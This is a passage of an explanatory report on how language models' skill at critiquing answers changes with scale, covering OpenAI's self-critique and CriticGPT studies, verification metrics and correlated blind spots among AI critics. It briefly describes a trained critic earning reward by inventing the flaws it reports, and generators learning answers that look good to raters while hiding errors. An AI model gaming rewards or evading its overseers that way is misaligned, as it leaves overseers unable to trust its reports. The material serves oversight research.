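# How the Ability to Write Critiques Changes with Model Size in Language Models

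## What a critic model does and how its size and skill are measured

A critic model is a language model that reads an answer to a question and writes critiques, which are comments that each name a specific flaw in the answer. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, and a model's critique of its own answer is a self-critique. Most general-purpose language models can do either job when prompted, though some developers also train models specially as critics. In an early study of how this ability changes with model size, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though the larger models' own answers were harder to fault. Later studies have moved from short summaries to code, clinical notes and mathematical proofs, and have tested far stronger models.

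*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from school arithmetic. Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack. The packs are buy-one-get-one-free, and she also has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost? PaLM-2-L, then a large Google model, counted the price of both packs, subtracted the coupon and divided the remaining $6 by eight razors to get 75 cents. Luo and colleagues then prompted the same model to check this solution. It wrote that the second pack was free, so Heather paid $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and concluded that the answer was incorrect. This is a self-critique because PaLM-2-L was both generator and critic.

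Critique matters because the people who train language models must judge answers they cannot easily check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, raters compare answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that nobody can spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay. A model may therefore learn to write answers that look good but contain errors the raters miss. A critic can direct raters to those errors. In the paper's experiment, people who read deliberately misleading summaries found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. Each summary took about ten minutes to evaluate, but answers can now take far longer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra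 got 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations right, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. AI also writes code faster than people can review it, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

### Telling, saying and fixing

To check an answer, a model has to recognize that something is wrong, explain what is wrong, and fix it. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on each skill as a separate task. One of their examples is a story about a quiet king who turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. The generator's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom. Recognizing the flaw means answering "yes" when asked whether the summary has one. Explaining it means writing that the summary should mention the video game, and fixing it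 means rewriting the summary so that it does.

Some checkers return only a score or a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, call these discriminative verifiers, and call those that write text generative verifiers. Even a critic that writes text can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, for example by rejecting the incorrect razor answer because of an imaginary error in the division.

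Luo and colleagues scored only the verdict, on the ground that sound reasoning and right conclusions usually go together. Evidence from stronger models shows how far that assumption can mislead. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts mark the errors in a set of 888 model-written proofs and then ran critics on the same proofs. When a rejection counted only if the critic's reasons also agreed with the experts' analysis, the average rate at which the critics rejected invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, which means that about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. (Another language model compared the reasons, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time.)

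The same problem occurs in training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic for giving proofs the same scores as experts, but recognised that it could earn the full reward while inventing the issues it reported. They added a second model to check whether those issues existed. The average quality rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same, so a test of scores alone would have shown no progress. The gain is probably overstated, because the ratings came from the same second model that was used to train the critic.

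A model's critique–judgement gap is how much better it is at telling that an answer is flawed than at stating the flaw. A model can also be better at locating errors than at judging whether there is one. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The most common failure was to report an error in both. On one dataset, the models still pointed to the erroneous sentence in about 70% of these failed pairs. Such a critic might help a doctor find the error in a flawed note but not decide which notes are flawed.

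A model's ability to find errors can also differ from its ability to fix them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) starts from a 2024 finding by Tyen and colleagues that models can fix an error once shown where it is, but cannot reliably find it themselves. *CriticBench* (2024), a different benchmark from Luo and colleagues' of the same name, measures answering, critique and correction. Models that did better at one generally did better at the others, but a given model often succeeded on different questions in each, and weaker models were less consistent. *RealCritic* (2025) grades a critique by the correction it leads to. This ties the score to a useful result, but a capable model can sometimes solve the problem from scratch regardless of its critique.

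### Measures of skill

The most direct measure of a written critique is a human rating of its helpfulness. Saunders and colleagues asked people whether a critique was valid and helpful, yes or no. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used a finer scheme for CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review code. Contractors saw four critiques of the same code at once, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7 for overall helpfulness. They also rated how completely each critique covered the serious problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. These separate ratings help when it is unclear whether a critique that finds a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better than one that raises two accurate quibbles.

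These ratings are relative, and McAleese and colleagues summarised them as Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If two critics have scores A and B, the probability that raters prefer the first is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A critic with a 100-point lead is therefore preferred about 64% of the time. Elo scores from different studies cannot be compared because the scale has no natural zero.

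The share of known bugs a critic catches is a less subjective measure of its skill. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into model-written code and describe each one, so that raters could check critiques against the descriptions. The result depends heavily on which bugs are inserted. Contractors were supposed to keep a bug only if an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder than most. The measure also favors longer critiques, which catch more of the inserted bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist.

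Most benchmarks score verdicts, because a program can do it cheaply. The flaw detection rate is the share of flawed answers that the critic rejects. The acceptance rate is the share of sound answers that it accepts, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Suppose that a critic checks 100 answers, 40 of them flawed:

| | Critic flags | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
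| Sound answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |

A critic that detects 30 of 40 flaws (75%) and accepts 48 of 60 sound answers (80%) has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, the average of the two rates. Its plain accuracy is almost the same, at 78%. The two measures differ more for a critic that accepts every answer, which would get 60% on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as random guessing.

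Some studies instead report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is lower than the ordinary average when the rates differ. In Kong and colleagues' verdict scores, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of invalid ones. The ordinary average of those figures is about 67%, and the balanced F1 is 54.4%. Either summary can hide how many flaws the critic misses, which is usually what a reader most wants to know.

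Papers differ on which answers they count as "positive", so the same term can refer to different things. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of model-written solutions to competition problems, treats a sound answer as positive, so its "true positive rate" is the acceptance rate. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) do the same. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hard2Verify data but treats an answer that contains an error as positive. Under the first convention, the "false positives" in the table above are the 10 flawed answers that the critic accepted, and under the second they are the 12 sound answers that it flagged. The rest of this report uses "flaw detection rate" and "acceptance rate", which mean the same under both conventions.

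All of these verdict measures depend on correct labels for which answers are flawed, and the labels are often wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 152 cases from three benchmarks in which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. In 148 of them, the question, the answer key or the grader was at fault. The error rate across whole benchmarks is much lower, because the review covered only cases where a strong model seemed to fail completely. But a test of critics would label the answers in these cases as flawed and penalise a critic that rightly accepted them. This problem should grow as generators improve, because real flaws become rarer and mislabelled answers make up a larger share of those labelled flawed.

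### Ways to scale up a critic

The most familiar measure of size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Zhou and colleagues compared open models of 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Companies often keep this number secret, which is one reason Luo and colleagues could not place ChatGPT on their size curves. Parameter counts also mean little when comparing families of models with different training. In Kong and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B, whose names indicate their size in billions of parameters, rejected invalid proofs for the right reasons at nearly the same rate, 32.0% and 30.7%.

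Model scale can be expressed as pretraining compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training on general text. McAleese and colleagues expressed the size of their critics as a fraction of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Saunders and colleagues, whose five models had seen different pretraining data, instead expressed scale with a measure of prediction error after fine-tuning.

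Critique training is further training in writing critiques or checking answers, and it can make a model a better critic without making it larger. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the 2024 study started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of one partly trained model. McAleese and colleagues extended the trend line to estimate that a model without critique training would need around 30 times the pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. They called the extrapolation naive, and it comes from a single task. Still, it shows why comparing a small critic that had critique training with a large one that didn't is a poor way to measure the effect of size.

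The remaining option is to use more computation while the critic runs, which is called test-time compute. A critic can reason at greater length before it answers, as reasoning models are trained to do through reinforcement learning. A developer can also run the critic many times. CriticGPT's search procedure drew 28 samples for each piece of code, and Shao and colleagues generated 64 separate analyses of each candidate proof. Best-of-N sampling uses extra computation for both generation and critique, since the generator writes N answers and the critic rates them to decide which one to keep.

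Running a critic more times on each proof can catch more flaws, but it can also raise more false alarms. Barkallah and colleagues note that if a proof passes only when every run accepts it, an extra run can add objections but never remove one. Kong and colleagues applied this rule with eight runs per proof to a critic they had trained. Its flaw detection rate rose from 77.0% to 85.0% and its acceptance rate fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. This is a good tradeoff, but they measured it on only 94 proofs.

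### Two questions about scale

A larger critic can do better than a smaller one on a fixed set of answers but worse when the answers also come from a larger model. Suppose a small critic detects 60% of the flaws in answers from a generator of the same size. A critic ten times as large might detect 75% of the flaws in those answers but only 50% of the flaws in answers from a generator as large as itself. Its detection rate would then be 15 points higher than the small critic's on the fixed set, but 10 points lower when each critic is tested on a generator of its own size.

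Critiquing probably gets harder as the models being critiqued improve. Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators' errors are harder to detect than weak ones'. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's mistakes also became harder for human raters to notice as its accuracy improved.

A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean that more flaws get through, because better generators also make fewer mistakes. If the critic in the table reviewed 100 answers from a stronger generator that got only 10 wrong, and detected just half of those, it would miss 5 flawed answers, compared with 10 before. But if it still accepted 80% of sound answers, it would also flag 18 of the 90 sound ones. False alarms would then make up 18 of its 23 flags, compared with 12 of 42 before. A person who checked every flag would spend most of the time on sound answers, unless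 the critic's acceptance rate for sound answers also rose.

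## Arguments that critique should improve faster or slower than generation

Whether critics can keep up with improving generators depends partly on how hard it is to find a flaw compared with avoiding it.

### Checking can be easier than solving

One reason to expect critique to improve faster than generation is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues tested their models on a clear case, 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The solver must set every variable to true or false so that at least one part of each clause holds. Their example has nine variables and therefore 512 possible settings, and each extra variable doubles that number. A critic only has to go down the list of clauses and name one that fails, and a reader can confirm the critique by checking that clause's three variables.

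Nobody has proved that this advantage must exist, even for 3-SAT. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, and whether the two differ is an open question. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, was that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Neither result settles whether P and NP differ. Even a proof that they differ would reveal little about summaries or essays, which have no formal rule for what counts as a good answer.

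The critic's advantage also depends on what the answer claims. Saunders and colleagues used only puzzles that had a solution. If a generator could answer "this puzzle has no solution", a critic might have to solve the puzzle to show that the answer was wrong.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives examples of tasks where checking an answer is easier than, about as hard as, or harder than producing one. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. Preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests beforehand can make checking much faster.

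Finding a flaw can also take more work than confirming it. In another of Saunders and colleagues' tasks, a critique of a sum identifies one wrong digit and gives the correct one. The critic may have to redo most of the addition to find that digit, but a reader can usually confirm the error by checking only a column or two. A critique can therefore save the reader work even when finding the flaw is no easier for the critic than solving the problem.

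Where checking is easier than solving, models of any given size should be better at it, but that lead could grow, stay the same or shrink as models grow. Wei's argument suggests that it will often shrink. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and receives a score for each, so developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers they can score quickly and reliably. Generation should therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check.

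Factual knowledge shows a similar pattern, in which judgment leads early and generation later catches up. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could supply it themselves, and generation usually caught up with more training. Davidson and colleagues found the same order in much larger models from OpenAI and Google, using real facts. The gap closed earlier for stock prices, which many web pages report, than for basketball scores, and it never fully closed for winning lottery numbers. But these tests only required judging single facts, which is much simpler than explaining a flaw in a long answer.

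### Why critique might lag behind

The most direct objection, which Saunders and colleagues raised about self-critique, is that a model that could recognize a flaw might not have made it. They replied that recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them. Another reply is that a generator writes from beginning to end, so it can commit to an early mistake that is obvious once the answer is complete. This reply is weaker for reasoning models, which can check and revise a draft before they answer. If a model has already removed every flaw it can find, asking it to critique the final answer probably won't reveal many more. A separate critic could still help if it had more time or information than the generator.

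Training can also make the remaining errors subtler. When developers penalize the flaws that a critic reports, the generator learns to avoid them, so the critic can detect a smaller share of the remaining flaws even if its skill hasn't changed. Saunders and colleagues, who had trained their models only to imitate human examples, wrote in 2022 that they did not know whether critique would still improve with scale if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

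For some tasks, evaluating an answer may be as hard as producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it may require answering difficult economic questions, and judging those answers may require predicting the effects of climate change.

Saunders and colleagues expected that judging an answer would usually be easier than writing a good one or explaining what is wrong with a bad one. They had no general expectation about whether critiques or answers would be harder to write. For example, criticizing a bad plot is easier than writing a good story, but a person who can smile well for a photograph may struggle to explain why someone else's smile looks fake.

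### A bound on generation errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a mathematical link between generating and checking. It applies to base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. The proof turns a base model into a checker of plausible statements, some valid and some wrong. Call the number of valid statements |V| and the number of wrong ones |E|. The checker accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The test is an even mixture of valid statements from the training text and wrong statements picked at random. The result is:

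generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error rate is the probability that the model produces a wrong statement. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could fit its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

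The proof uses the fact that twice the classification error rate equals the share of valid text that the checker rejects plus the share of wrong statements that it accepts. Each accepted wrong statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of wrong statements accepted is at most the model's probability of generating an accepted wrong statement. The share of valid text rejected is within δ of the model's total probability for all rejected statements. At most |V| of these are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total. The rest is the probability of generating a rejected wrong statement. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality.

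When the model answers questions, the second term is the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the mixture, it must give a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time.

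The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors; Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when it does. The theorem does not show that every language model must make errors. A system could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would not be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires.

The inequality implies that a calibrated model that classifies badly must also generate badly, but one that classifies well can still generate badly. Models could therefore be much better at checking than at generating, but the bound doesn't prove that they are. The factor of two also doesn't mean that checking is twice as easy, because random guessing misclassifies only half of the mixture, while a generator can be wrong every time.

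The implications for critique are weaker still, because the mixture contains random errors, whereas a critic has to find the errors that a generator actually makes. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a person's real birthday and 40% to one wrong date, and the training text always gives the real date. The checker accepts both dates and rejects the other 363. It misclassifies only 0.14% of the mixture but detects none of the wrong dates that the model generates. The checker also returns only a verdict, and the theorem does not cover the ability to explain a flaw.

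### Shared blind spots

Adding critics helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose a generator makes an error in 20% of its answers and a critic independently misses 10% of those errors. Undetected errors then remain in 2% of answers, and a second independent critic would cut that to 0.2%. But if 30% of the errors are of a kind that neither the generator nor the critics can detect, those errors alone affect 6% of answers. If each critic independently misses 10% of the other errors, one critic leaves undetected errors in 7.4% of answers and two leave them in about 6.1%, and adding more similar critics can't reduce this below 6%.

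Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general formula for this limit. Let s be the share of the generator's answers that are sound and b the share of its errors that the critics can never detect. If the critics accept every sound answer, the share of accepted answers that are sound cannot exceed s / (s + (1 − s) × b). In the example above, that is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 93%.

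Adding critics can also give diminishing returns when every error has some chance of being caught, because the errors that survive one check tend to be those that similar critics also miss. Han calculates a case in which half of the answers are wrong, each critic misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between two critics' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about 20 times the rate for independent critics. If the critics also reject some sound answers, further checks can eventually remove sound answers faster than wrong ones.

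Several studies have found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this trend.

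More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.20. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though three different companies made them. Mislabeled examples may account for part of this, because when good judges disagree with only 8% of the labels, a few wrong labels can make them appear to share many errors. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause.

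They also found that a strong judge and a small open one shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Making different errors does not always make up for lower accuracy, though. Adding the five small models to six strong ones made the group's errors more independent, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

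Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model failed. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With independent errors, the expected number would be less than one.

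If blind spots grow with capability, they could cancel the gains from better generators. When a generator errs on 10% of answers and its critics cannot detect 60% of those errors, at least 6% of answers will contain undetected errors, the same minimum as in the earlier example. But the studies by Kim, Goel, Hossain, Chen and Kohli measured wrong answers or wrong choices, not missed flaws in a written solution. A critic may notice an invalid step in a solution to a problem it cannot solve, so critics' blind spots could overlap less than these figures suggest.

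### Predictions about scale

The arguments make similar predictions when a larger critic checks a fixed set of answers, but they differ when the generator grows too.

| Argument | Fixed set of answers | Answers from a generator of the critic's size |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is easier than solving | Detection rises, even on problems the critic cannot solve | Detection can stay high, though generation may catch up |
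| Models avoid the flaws they understand | Detection rises | Detection is low, especially in self-critique |
| Larger models make subtler errors | Detection rises | Detection falls unless critics improve faster than errors become harder to find |
| Evaluating is as hard as doing | Detection rises roughly in step with the critic's own ability to do the task | Critics gain little or no lead over generators |
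| Models share blind spots | Detection rises up to a limit | The limit falls if errors become more alike, and similar critics add little |

Kalai and colleagues' bound gives no prediction for either column, because it relates two abilities of one model, not how fast each improves. A rising detection rate on fixed answers is compatible with all five arguments, but it would support the first more specifically if critics also found flaws in answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

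## Human ratings of critiques from models of increasing size

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models of increasing size critique both a shared set of answers and their own answers, and had people judge the critiques. The models are far weaker than those of 2026, but the study is the source of OpenAI's claim that scale improves critique-writing more than summary-writing. How well it supports that claim depends on what the models had to do and how reliably people could judge the critiques.

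### The task, the training and the measure of scale

The main task was topic-based summarization, in which a model summarizes one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. OpenAI's contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, wrote one to eight questions about each passage that took more than a keyword search to answer. They usually included a topic the passage didn't cover, for which the right summary is empty. They wrote more than 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages.

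On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a former colleague of the team discusses OpenAI's results and gives a randomly drawn example. A model summarized an article about the 1997 Singer Akai Cup, a cricket tournament, by naming the host city and the three national teams. Its self-critique was "The answer should mention the winners of the tournament." Its revised summary added that Sri Lanka won. The critique is correct and useful, though a reader could fairly object that a short summary must leave something out.

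OpenAI collected the training data in rounds. It first trained a model on labelers' summaries. Labelers then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, each raising one specific problem, with a severity from minor to critical. After more training, the model wrote critiques and labelers marked which ones were valid and helpful. The final training set for topic-based summarization held about 6,000 summaries, 15,000 critiques, 14,000 rewritten summaries and 42,000 judgements of critiques. OpenAI trained the models to imitate all of these examples together, along with some older question-answering and summarization data.

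Because of this joint training, the same network wrote both the answer and the self-critique. If the critic missed a flaw, it was not because it was a weaker model than the generator. Saunders and colleagues expected that any mistake the model "knew about" when answering would also be known to it when critiquing.

The prompt always told the model that the summary had a flaw, so the model wrote critiques even of perfect summaries, and those critiques were bound to be unhelpful. The study therefore reports two rates of helpfulness, one for all summaries and one for only those in which a labeler had also found something to criticize.

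Saunders and colleagues ranked their five pretrained models by loss after fine-tuning, because differences in pretraining data made parameter counts hard to compare. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. It is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gives to each word or word-piece that actually comes next. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.5 to about 61%. Among models that could be compared directly, higher parameter counts correlated closely with lower loss.

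A chart drawn this way shows whether larger models do better, but not how much a tenfold increase in parameters would improve the critiques. The horizontal axis is also probably not independent of the ratings. The fine-tuning examples included human critiques, so a model that imitates critiques well should have a lower loss partly for that reason. The charts may therefore show, to some extent, only that models good at predicting human critiques write critiques that humans like.

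### Larger models criticized themselves better

Larger models wrote better summaries. The share in which labelers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best. The flaws in larger models' summaries were also harder to criticize. Saunders and colleagues had models critique other models' summaries and counted only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw. Larger critics were more likely to write a helpful critique, but summaries from larger models were less likely to receive one.

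In self-critique, the critic and the generator grow together, so these two effects work against each other. The critic's improvement was the larger effect. Labelers rated larger models' self-critiques helpful more often, both across all summaries and across only the flawed ones.

The rise in helpful critiques across all summaries was harder to achieve, because the share of summaries in which labelers saw a flaw fell from over 85% to under 70% as the models grew. If a critique can help only when the labeler also sees a flaw, the critics' success rate on flawed summaries had to rise by more than a fifth (85/70 ≈ 1.21) just to keep the overall share of helpful critiques level. Since that share rose, the success rate must have risen by even more.

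This result counts against the argument that a model able to recognize a flaw would have avoided it. Self-critique did not stall as the models improved, at least over this range of sizes and for models that wrote their summaries in one pass. The result is weaker support for OpenAI's claim that critique-writing improved more than summary-writing. It shows that the models became better critics faster than their summaries became hard to criticize, but it doesn't score the two skills on a single scale. The same paper also attempted that comparison, with less clear results.

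On summaries with known flaws, labelers found even the best model's critiques helpful substantially less often than critiques written by other people. They preferred its critiques to those of InstructGPT, a general assistant that OpenAI had trained with human feedback from the same pretrained model. InstructGPT had no training on this task, and Saunders and colleagues were surprised at how helpful its critiques were. Some ability to criticize seems to come with general capability, before any critique training.

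Labelers could also rate a critique as helpful when it addressed only a minor error. One of the paper's randomly chosen samples concerns an article about why Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wanted a more limited view of human rights. The model's summary described property rights and religious freedom as his foremost "principals". The largest model wrote eight critiques of the summary, five of them distinct, and all were about that word. Labelers marked the three distinct critiques that proposed "principles" as helpful and the two that proposed adding a letter as unhelpful. None addressed whether the summary gave Pompeo's reasons correctly.

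Under a yes-or-no rating, a critique that corrects spelling counts as much as one that finds a serious factual error. Some of the improvement with scale could therefore come from larger models phrasing small corrections more accurately. Because of this risk, when Saunders and colleagues compared their critic with people and InstructGPT, they also asked labelers to mark the critiques that were clearly and unambiguously helpful.

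### Four tasks that a program can grade

Reliance on human ratings was the weakness of the summarization results, so Saunders and colleagues repeated the scaling test on four tasks where a program could check whether a critique was right. The first two were 3-SAT and adding six-digit numbers. In the third, the generator alphabetized a list of words, and a valid critique named a missing word, an extra word or two neighboring words in the wrong order. The fourth used RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. The generator answered several multiple-choice questions about a passage, and the critic had to name a question with a wrong answer and give the right one.

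When an answer was wrong, larger models generally wrote valid critiques more often, as they had with summaries, but the trends were less consistent.

Part of the reason may be the training data. For summaries, all five models learned from the same examples. For the four exact tasks, each model first learned to answer from 100,000 examples, then learned to judge and criticize its own answers from 50,000 critiques. Each model therefore trained on the mistakes of a model its own size, so any difference between models on these tasks reflects both size and training data. Some models were also right so often, or wrong so often, that there were too few distinct examples of the rarer kind, and the researchers had to repeat some.

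The tasks may also have made weak models look better at self-critique than they were. The critic gets full credit for naming any one misplaced pair, and a badly sorted list contains many, while a nearly perfect list may contain only one. As with summaries, larger models write answers that are harder to critique and are also better critics, but difficulty and skill need not increase at the same relative rate in every task.

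### Using critiques to improve an answer

Critiques can also be tested by how they affect the next draft. Saunders and colleagues had each model rewrite its own summaries in several ways, and labelers compared the results with the originals. A win rate of 50% means that labelers preferred the new summaries no more often than the originals. A model could keep its original summary if it rated that version higher, so it did not have to replace a good summary with a worse one.

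Every step, including the choice among several candidates, used the same model. When it chose between summaries, it took the one it considered least likely to contain a flaw, and when it chose between critiques, it took the one it considered most likely to be helpful. For the largest models, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | What the model wrote | Result for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
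| Best of eight answers | Eight fresh summaries | Clearly better than the original |
| Direct refinement | One rewrite, with no critique | Better again |
| Refinement with one critique | One critique, then a rewrite | At most slightly better than direct refinement |
| Refinement with the best of eight critiques | Eight critiques, then a rewrite | Better than direct refinement |
| Best of eight direct refinements | Eight rewrites, with no critique | As good as using critiques, and possibly better |

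The smallest models gained little or nothing from any kind of refinement. Without the option of keeping the original summary, they did exceptionally badly at rewriting it to address a critique. OpenAI said in its announcement that large models could use their self-critiques to improve their outputs but small models could not.

The last row of the table weakens the case that the critiques caused the improvement. A large model with enough attempts did about as well when it rewrote its summary without first critiquing it. Both methods also improved with scale, so the growing gains from refinement could come from a growing ability to rewrite. Similarly, the small models may have failed to benefit because they wrote poor critiques or because they couldn't act on good ones.

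Writing eight critiques and one rewrite takes roughly as much computation as writing eight new summaries, and Saunders and colleagues found the two methods competitive. They concluded that critiques might not be worth the computation if the only aim is a better summary. However, a person can read and check a critique, which isn't possible when a model rewrites a summary without writing one.

The former colleague who discussed OpenAI's work on the Alignment Forum found it somewhat persuasive that better critiques led to better rewrites. But he thought a win rate of about 60% was too low to be decisive evidence of critique quality, since something else about the procedure might explain it.

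### What the labelers could and couldn't see

The study's best-known result comes from an experiment in which labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws, and they spotted the planted flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time instead of 27%. The critiques did not appreciably slow them down. Saunders and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with critiques from smaller models, so it shows that one model's critiques were useful but does not show how usefulness changes with model size.

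Many of the extra flaws were minor, although labelers also found more major and critical ones. The people who wrote the misleading summaries, and so knew what was wrong with them, judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers. This suggests the extra critiques were not simply false alarms that labelers had accepted on trust.

In an earlier experiment, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped a labeler choose the better of two summaries, using the combined choice of five unassisted labelers as the right answer. Critiques written by people produced a significant improvement, while those written by the model produced a small one that was within the noise. The team dropped the test because it required so much labeling.

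The main experiment also showed that labelers miss flaws, which is a problem for the scaling results. Working alone, they found something to criticize in 54% of the best model's summaries. When they could see its critiques, they found something in 78%, and their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries covered longer passages than the training data did, so the percentages don't carry over directly to the scaling test. Still, some of the summaries that labelers called flawless in that test probably had flaws too.

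If labelers miss more flaws in the work of larger models, the restriction to "flawed" summaries would favor those models, because it would remove the summaries with the subtlest flaws and leave the large critics mainly with flaws that people could see for themselves. Labelers can also reject a correct critique because they fail to confirm it, which would instead hide some of the large critics' skill. The data can't show which error was more common.

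Labelers also disagreed with each other. Two labelers comparing the same pair of critiques agreed about 75% of the time, and agreement on pairs of summaries was no better. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models write more fluent and plausible text, and people who can't fully check a critique will rate it higher if it is plausible. The results on planted flaws ease this concern somewhat, but only for the best model.

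The training data could also have made the trend steeper than it should be, although Saunders and colleagues believed the effect was minimal. Labelers had mostly criticized summaries by fairly capable models, so the data resembled the larger models' summaries more closely than the smaller models'. When small models critiqued their own summaries, those summaries were worse than most of the ones in the training data.

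The models had also learned only by imitation. A critic trained this way is unlikely to point out a problem that no labeler would have written down, which limits it to near the labelers' own ability. Reinforcement learning could raise that limit, and OpenAI used it two years later to train CriticGPT. Saunders and colleagues did not promise that the trend would hold under such training, and wrote that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend". They did think that models had only recently become large enough to criticize realistic work at all, which is consistent with their smallest models failing to improve their own summaries.

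### Anthropic's test of revising without a critique

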